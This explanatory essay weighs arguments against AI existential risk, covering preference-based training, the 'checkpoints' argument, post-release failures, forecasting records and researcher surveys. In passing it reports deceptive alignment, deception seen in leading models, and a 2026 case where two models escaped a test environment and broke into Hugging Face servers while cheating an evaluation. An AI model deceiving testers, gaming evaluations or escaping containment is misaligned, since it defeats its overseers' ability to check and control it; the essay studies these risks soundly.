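Some early safety research has been useful. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano published a method for training a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the program controlling a simulated robot or playing a game, and asked which behaviour was better. A second program learned to predict the answers, and the first was trained to behave in ways the second predicted people would prefer. In the same month, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers later applied the group's method to the language models behind these chatbots, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips, and it became a standard step in making the models helpful and less offensive.

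Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mention learning from human preferences as an example of safety research that need not wait for larger models. The skeptics Narayanan and Kapoor also see its value, writing that aligning models has been effective in reducing harmful or biased outputs and "instrumental in their commercial deployment". So a safety method used on game-playing programs also worked on a kind of system its inventors had not studied, which Littman's argument would have given people reason to doubt.

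It is a modest success, however. Christiano's group experimented on programs that already existed, and developers were using the method on chatbots about five years later. The example shows that work on today's systems can carry over to the next ones, but not that people can protect themselves against a machine that would take several more discoveries to build. The method also relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which may not be possible when the answers draw on much more knowledge than they have. And because the method helped companies sell chatbots, someone who wants AI to advance more slowly could count its success as a harm. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a writer who holds that progress is bad if it brings the deadline for solving the problem closer without helping to solve it.

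Other early work has found less use. In 2013 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, studied how a program that acts on formal proofs could trust a successor that it had written. Today's leading systems do not choose their actions by proving theorems about their successors, though the mathematics may yet matter for some other kind of machine. As Bengio says of deep learning, the makers design how a system learns, not how it behaves. Littman's description fits rather well here, because the industry built a different kind of machine from the one that the researchers had precisely described and hoped to make safe.

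Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that k depends on how closely early researchers can tie their work to systems they can run and test, and that assigning one value of k to the whole field would be a mistake.

### The checkpoints argument

Even if early research seldom carries over, people might not need it, provided that they can stop and think again on the way to a dangerous machine. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from several public remarks. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. LeCun gave similar advice in the interview that NDTV relays. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would want to preserve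 them for that reason, until the whole economy ran without human labour. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though he is mainly worried about malicious use.)

Put together, and slightly shortened, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints.
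2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at the checkpoints.

The conclusion is only that people can prevent a catastrophe, not that they will, and many people who worry about AI risk would accept the whole argument. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was itself an attempt to use a checkpoint. To support not worrying, the argument also needs the premise that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and will act.

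Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a machine could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems, and keep copies of itself in many places. These abilities follow almost directly from the definition of a superintelligence, which has to exceed people at persuasion and planning too. Anyone who accepts that this machine exists and is hostile has probably already conceded that it is too late to shut it down. A defender of the checkpoints should instead argue that weaker machines will come first and give people practice.

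Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and takes the order literally, ignoring traffic laws or stealing the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations, in their view, let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a machine without common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything. The researcher Rohin Shah made a related point in 2019, saying that AI systems would probably fail in ways short of extinction before they failed in ways that caused it. He thought people would learn from those failures, just as they had begun to study fairness after noticing that AI systems were unfair.

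If this is right, it supplies the early warning that the case for waiting depends on, but only if the faults show up in early tests. A system might behave well during testing and badly once it has enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and think it helps that developers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to detect deception. Swoboda and colleagues are less hopeful about looking inside, because researchers have found that some plausible explanations of how a model works were misleading.

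They see two obstacles to stopping at the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, even though AI models have gained new abilities that nobody predicted. They would then have to agree not to build it, even though a company might profit by playing down the risk.

### Failures that people noticed after release

Some past failures show how such warnings arrive. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected users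 to have.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis tool to explain why hospitals and other cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. But the tool fits poorly with their claim that a bad system will fail its early tests, because it passed them. People found the fault when the tool was already advising doctors about patients, but they could survive and correct it, as Shah's argument predicts.

The AI Futures Project cites a case from July 2025, when the social network X released an update to its built-in chatbot, Grok, that according to the group nobody had tested. Over several hours, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent sexual descriptions of its parent company's chief executive. The company took it down briefly and then put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group argues that cautious hospitals do not determine how quickly AI is deployed, because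 the boldest company can release a system before anyone else has finished testing theirs. As a checkpoint, the episode was partly reassuring, since people noticed the problem within hours and the company could still switch the system off. But the failure was easy to notice because it happened in public and in plain language, and the interruption did little to change how people used Grok.

The pause letter of 2023 had less effect. Swoboda and colleagues report that no leading developer joined, and that companies went on to build more powerful models and connect them to the internet. They infer that if developers could not agree to stop while the profits were still small, there is no good reason to expect restraint when the stakes are highest. That is too much to infer from one refusal. The letter asked competitors to stop together when there had been no accident and there was no particular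 fault to repair. A company could reject that and still halt its own system after a serious failure. The refusal is better evidence about the checkpoint that Pinker relies on, where developers would have to give up building a machine that had not yet harmed anyone.

People also have to prepare for checkpoints in advance. A developer can't follow Pinker's advice without being able to tell whether the next model is too dangerous to build, and Schmidt's advice requires somebody to be watching and a switch that works. The early warning systems and incident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help, and so would commitments to stop if tests give certain results. Much of this work can begin on present systems, without a design for superintelligence, so skeptics who trust in checkpoints have a reason to want it done before the first important one.

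## How have forecasts that advanced AI is far away turned out?

Skeptics who want to wait usually rely on a forecast that there is plenty of time. Etzioni said AI had a long way to go, and Ng talked of hundreds or thousands of years. People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s and have made bad mistakes in both directions.

### Three reports from Stanford

Since 2014 Stanford University has run the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which recruits a panel of experts every five years to assess the field. According to AI100, the idea came from the computer scientist Eric Horvitz after a 2008–2009 panel raised questions about the long-term future of AI that were too large for a single study.

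The first AI100 panel, whose 17 members included the skeptics Etzioni and Brooks, reported in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016), a summary, repeats the panel's finding of "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, or was likely to in the near future. In its overview for AI100, the panel went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

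Russell agreed with the finding about imminence, and Tegmark called the claim about impossibility controversial, according to a news article that gotcha! reposted. In 2019 Russell objected that the panel had given no argument or evidence for the impossibility claim, and asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

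He is right that the overview gives no argument. But the remark is one sentence contrasting AI with the movies, in a study of how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. "A race of superhuman robots" is also a narrower idea than a machine that thinks better than people do. Perhaps the panel's mistake was to give an opinion on a question it had not studied, in a report that readers would take as the field's considered view.

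Its forecasts about city life are a better test. The panel expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and thought that city-dwellers would then own fewer cars and live further from work. It also observed that there was no "general purpose" AI, and that each application took years of research and careful, unique construction. Ten years later, driverless taxis work in some cities but most people still drive, so the panel was too optimistic about a technology it had examined closely. It did not foresee the most important development, general-purpose AI, which millions of people now use.

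Littman, who made the comparison with airbags, chaired the second panel. Its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022), answers 14 questions about AI and its effects on society. One of the answers, AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), describes the implications of losing meaningful control over AI systems as "more concerning" as the systems become more capable and society relies on them more. The panel also mentioned research into making AI depend less on explicit objectives that are easy to get wrong, which Russell had proposed. The tone changed markedly in five years, though this may be partly because most of the panel's members were new.

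A third panel, of 12 members under Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among its conclusions that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The panel says AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond it. Wooldridge also gave a talk on the report, and Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) lists among its topics why the field's insiders underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer.

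None of these conclusions is a forecast that superintelligence is near. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel thinks that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

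### Rutherford's moonshine

Russell's best-known example of a failed denial comes from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times the next morning and was annoyed. While walking in London, he thought of a way to get that power. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

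Rutherford may have meant something narrower. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by the proton beam of a new accelerator, which would be a hopeless way to generate power. In a fuller version of the remark, which the quotation page *Ernest Rutherford* credits to the Calgary Daily Herald, he called the bombardment of atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He said the knowledge might have practical value some day, but he saw no sign of it yet.

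The historian of science John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford understood more about the possibilities than the word "moonshine" suggests. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly describes Rutherford's fear that people might unleash the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, later recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him around 1930 to keep an eye on the subject.

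If Jenkin is right, this is a weaker example of scientific misjudgement than Russell makes it. It is also a reason to be careful with public reassurance, since people who read "moonshine" in the newspaper did not learn what Rutherford thought might happen. (Nobody has shown that today's AI skeptics believe one thing and say another.)

Szilard's idea took nine years to become a working reactor. He did not yet know which element would release the extra neutrons, and his own experiments failed to find one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. Nine years is not long to prepare for nuclear energy, but it is much longer than Russell's version implies.

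Nuclear physics also has an example of a forecast that was too optimistic. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. There are still no fusion power stations. Anyone can cite Rutherford or Bhabha to suit an argument, so forecasts about AI itself are more useful.

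### Early dates that passed

For decades, people who forecast AI were more like Bhabha and expected progress too soon. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer working on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, though people often remember the proposal as a promise to solve them all that summer. Later forecasts were wilder. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

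People who said in 1965 or 1985 that human-level AI was decades away were right. Funders lost patience with the field after each of those dates. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had failed to deliver what researchers had promised, and both Britain and the United States cut their support. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Companies found these expensive to maintain and prone to fail on unfamiliar cases, and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

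In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 published statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast. People had been making such forecasts since the middle of the twentieth century, so forecasts of about 20 years plainly did not reflect how close human-level AI was.

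Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and people still quote this finding. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong agreed. So the study is good evidence that forecasts contradicted one another and that many early ones failed, but not that expertise is useless for forecasting AI. It also can't show how reliable distant forecasts are, because nobody can know before 2100 whether a forecast of 2100 was too early.

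Recent forecasts of when AI would gain particular abilities have more often been too late than too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo did so in about two. Etzioni cited AI's inability to pass a fourth-grade science test as evidence that it was at an early stage. In 2019 his institute announced a program that scored over 90% on an eighth-grade science test, excluding questions with diagrams.

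Examples like these are easy to select after the fact. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley avoided that problem in 2021 by paying forecasters to give their numbers in advance. They predicted that the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems would rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. But over the same years, forecasts for driverless cars put their arrival much too early, so no simple rule, such as halving every estimate, would correct for past errors.

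### The dates people give now

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when we will have "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which there is a 50% chance of this, according to their combined answers.

| Survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
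| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Someone relying on the 2022 forecast would have expected to have 38 years, but a year later the new forecast left only 24. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, so the 2042 forecast reflects what researchers thought nearly two years earlier.

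The forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that when the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the gap is hard to explain. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

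Other groups ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and each defines it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a demanding definition, AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

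As of July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. They had pushed back their forecast for "weakly general AI" to August 2028. That change may reflect the question's odd conditions rather than less confidence in AI as a whole. For example, the same system must pass a form of the Turing test and play an old Atari game.

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI rapidly improves itself in 2027. The group then moved its forecast later, and in 2026 moved it earlier again. By November its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones also reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, the consensus is that the extreme risks are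 more likely a few years away than a few months.

Most of these people are less certain than a single date suggests. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He calls the effect of AI improving itself one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Self-improvement might stall for lack of computing power, or it might go very fast. He also assigns some probability to dates after 2045, in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

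By his numbers, a protection that takes 15 years and is started at the end of 2026 will more likely than not arrive after AGI. This isn't the chance of a catastrophe, because AGI isn't necessarily dangerous. But Ng's argument for waiting depends on near-certainty that there are decades to spare, and none of these forecasts comes close to providing it, since a forecast with a median of 2050 can still include a substantial chance of AGI by 2035.

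### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new estimate was five to 20 years, though "without much confidence".

Hinton had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better. In early 2023 he came to suspect that digital networks already had an advantage over brains. Many copies of a model can each study different data and then combine what they learn by sharing changes to their connections, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, in words. He was also struck that language models with about a trillion connections knew far more than any person, even though a human brain has perhaps a hundred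 times as many. This suggested to him that the models' method of learning might be better than the brain's.

In 2015 Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion, because translation programs did so badly despite all the text they had been trained on. Hinton answered that a trained language model can learn a new task from a few examples, much as a person can. That is fair, though the model has still been trained on vastly more text than a person reads.

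Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was a few decades to a century away, but now thought it could be a few years to a couple of decades away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised him with their command of language. He still thought they lacked deliberate reasoning, but was no longer sure that adding it would take long.

Both men had specific reasons, which other people can examine without relying on the men's reputations. The reasons were not decisive. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same line of research, saw the same systems and still thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The earliest date in Hinton's range is 2028, so nobody can yet say whether his second forecast was better than his first.

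### Measuring tasks instead of asking for dates

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tries to measure progress directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline to estimate each model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

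The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). In 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record.

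If the horizon starts at 16 hours, reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings, or ten months at the faster rate and two years at the slower. This assumes that the trend continues, and METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would accept, and the tasks are tidier than most work. In 2025 METR examined how an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled 18 real programming jobs. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of its work ready to use without further changes. Newer models are much better, but a model that passes tests can still fall short of doing the job, so a month-long horizon doesn't necessarily mean that it could replace someone for a month.

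On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of whether AI was speeding up AI research itself. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it said the material could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to say exactly how much. A skeptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Until someone outside the company can check the data, the finding is a serious warning but not a sound basis for predicting when advanced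 AI will arrive.

### What had not appeared by 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a 2025 paper, compares *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with what AI systems had done from 2023 to 2025. It finds that none of the phenomena these works require had appeared: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal, irreparable misalignment. It describes the models of the time as narrow statistical artefacts.

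The description of AI as "narrow" has held up worst. Constantin reports that Wooldridge, introducing the 2026 AI100 report, said "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The claim about self-improvement now needs qualifying, because if METR is even roughly right, AI models are already helping to build their successors faster, though this is not yet a sustained process that runs without people.

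The claim about autonomy also needs qualifying. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped the company's isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. This falls short of a plan to take over the world, but the models did keep acting against the wishes of the people in charge. The paper's remaining claim stands, since no AI system has shown misalignment that was both lethal and beyond repair.

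The absence of these things in 2025 was evidence against anyone who had expected them by then, but weaker evidence against Russell or Bostrom, who had given no such date. The last item could hardly have served as a warning, because by the time people observed lethal misalignment that nobody could correct, it would have been too late to prepare.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. He attributes this to people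 looking to each other to decide whether something is an emergency, while trying to appear calm themselves. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He claims that no event will do this for AGI before it is very close. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and he ran one three years later. If experts can be that wrong about what they are about to achieve, people will always be able to find an expert who says there is plenty of time.

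So far, events fit this claim fairly well. ChatGPT, the warnings of 2023 and the incidents of 2026 alarmed many people without producing agreement that AGI was near. Mother Jones reports that many premises of the case for alarm remain "hotly contested", and METR's November report came out while the American midterm elections dominated the news. But people can learn from accumulating evidence without an alarm, and opinion did shift. The researchers' median date came much closer, Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in public, and some former skeptics have been partly persuaded.

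The claim is also hard to test, because we would expect continued disagreement whether AGI were near or far away. It is a reason not to treat the lack of consensus as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky describes asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The panelists were silent at first, and then two ventured answers. His question is useful for anyone who says it is too soon to worry, because answering it commits them to a warning sign in advance.

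In 2020, Etzioni named several "canaries in the coal mine" in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, including AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He expected people to have ample time to design safeguards after the canaries collapsed. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, though only in some places, and AI does part of the work of AI research, though under human direction. Etzioni could reasonably say that none of his canaries has collapsed yet. But his plan also requires the time between their collapse and the arrival of dangerous AI to be longer than the time needed to design safeguards, and he estimated neither.

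## Do AI researchers in fact dismiss the risk?

The argument from expertise works only if the people who build AI are not worried about superintelligence. In 2015, skeptics supported this claim with a handful of interviews. Surveys of thousands of researchers have since contradicted it. The survey results also don't support some of the summaries that people worried about AI now give.

### Four interviews and a letter to Congress

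In January 2015 Erik Sofge wrote in Popular Science that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence "sneaking up on them, now or in the future". He had interviewed Bengio, LeCun (then at Facebook), and the founders of the AI company Vicarious, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix. Russell objects in *Human Compatible* that the claim rested on these four interviews, and that all four had called the long-term safety of AI important.

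Sofge and Russell could both be right about what the four people thought. A researcher can believe that safety will matter eventually and spend no time on it today, and Sofge reported that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. But if all four thought long-term safety was important, Sofge had little basis for adding "or in the future". Four people, two of them from the same company, also cannot show what a whole field thinks. Popular Science claimed only, in its March issue, that "few" of those who work in AI were particularly worried. This is more cautious, but it is still a claim about numbers, and the magazine gave no count.

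David Kenny, the executive in charge of IBM's Watson AI system, made a stronger claim in a 27 June 2017 letter to the US Congress (*IBM Watson SVP to Congress*, Becker's Hospital Review). He disagreed with "fearful prophets" who predicted mass unemployment or an AI "overlord". He wrote that people who actually do the science of machine intelligence and apply it understand that the technology does not support such "fear-mongering".

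Sofge had said only that researchers were not worried. Kenny claimed that doing the work removes the worry, so anyone who has done the work and still worries is evidence against him. Russell is one such person, and he told Gizmodo in *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks* that the "fearful prophets" included Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and "a great many of the current leaders of AI research". Gizmodo also interviewed Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who supported Kenny. She attributed what she saw as unfounded fears to uninformed people and to "some who should know better". She therefore conceded that some of the people raising the alarm knew the subject.

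### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni tried to settle the question with data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

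AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows answered, or 41%:

| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in an article whose headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. They wrote that he had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anyone who expected superintelligence later than that did not think it dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. So by Etzioni's reasoning,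 neither Russell nor Bostrom believed that superintelligence was a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

The poll is good evidence that few AAAI fellows expected superintelligence soon, and this was worth telling a public that had been reading about killer robots. But "never" is the one answer that rules out danger from superintelligence, and only 20 of the 80 respondents gave it. The other 60 expected superintelligence at some point, and the poll does not show whether they feared it.

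Dafoe and Russell made a weaker case when they said what researchers did think. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". However, only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. The 15% also combines two very different outcomes, so someone who gave 14% to a mildly bad result and 1% to catastrophe would count towards the majority. Dafoe and Russell also suggested, as a jibe, that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. That would have been as misleading as the real headline, because people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

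The two sides hardly disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, Dafoe and Russell published a longer comparison of Etzioni's poll with Bostrom's survey and found the results similar.

In a friendly response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow in his article who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted the apology. Etzioni agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should assess claims about the risk with data. He said his article had provided such data, but he did not answer the objection that they were about something else.

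### Lists and open letters

Other people tried to refute the claim by naming researchers who were worried. Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015) listed ten living researchers, along with Turing and I. J. Good. Alexander included only respected industry scientists and professors with many highly cited papers. Each had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or about a near-term "singularity", the point when machines start improving themselves beyond human understanding.

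A researcher could qualify for the list by expecting a singularity, so it includes people who were not afraid of one. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. David McAllester, who worked on machine learning in Chicago, was worried and called self-improving machines "an incredibly dangerous scenario". But he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, and thought they would give researchers a good chance to test ways of keeping later systems friendly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the risks would start to matter in practice once AI passed human level, which he expected in the mid-2020s.

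Alexander thought that the skeptics and the people worried about AI both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and that neither group wanted panic or a ban on research. He therefore did not take his list as evidence of a deep split in the field. LeCun had said that people should design precautionary measures even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists often quoted as a voice of calm, thought that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander's description was fair in 2015, but it became less accurate once some of the people worried about AI began to call for a pause in its development.

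In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence with a much longer list of signatories. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Hinton, Horvitz, and Bengio, who was one of the four people Sofge had interviewed.

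After that statement, nobody could reasonably claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried. But people could sign it for different reasons. It contains no probability or date, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who thought it was 50%. It also includes no proposals for what anyone should do.

In 2026 employees of AI companies issued their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. That November TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported that employees and leaders of major AI companies had been raising concerns about the pace of development. Kenny had appealed to the experience of people who build and apply AI, but some of those with the most experience building the leading systems now say they are worried.

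A list of names can't show how common a view is. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) made this point about collections of quotations. Such collections show that worry about AI is no longer a fringe view, but readers also need to know how many researchers there are in total. More than 100 professors could still be a small share of the field. To find the share who are worried, someone has to ask researchers who have not volunteered an opinion.

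### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, whose forecasts of high-level machine intelligence appeared in the previous section, has surveyed the most people. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues, and it used two venues for the 2022 survey and six for the 2023 survey. The last three columns of the table give median answers, so half the respondents gave that probability or a higher one.

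| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | "Extremely bad" outcome | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | The same, caused by inability to control AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

For the fourth column, respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the fifth, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The question for the last column specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

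The medians in the last two columns are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by people failing to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median is twice as high. AI Impacts gave the two questions to different people, so this doesn't mean that any individual respondent was inconsistent. The longer question probably made the catastrophe seem more likely by reminding respondents of a way it could happen. If mentioning a cause can double the median, an argument shouldn't rely much on the difference between 5% and 10%.

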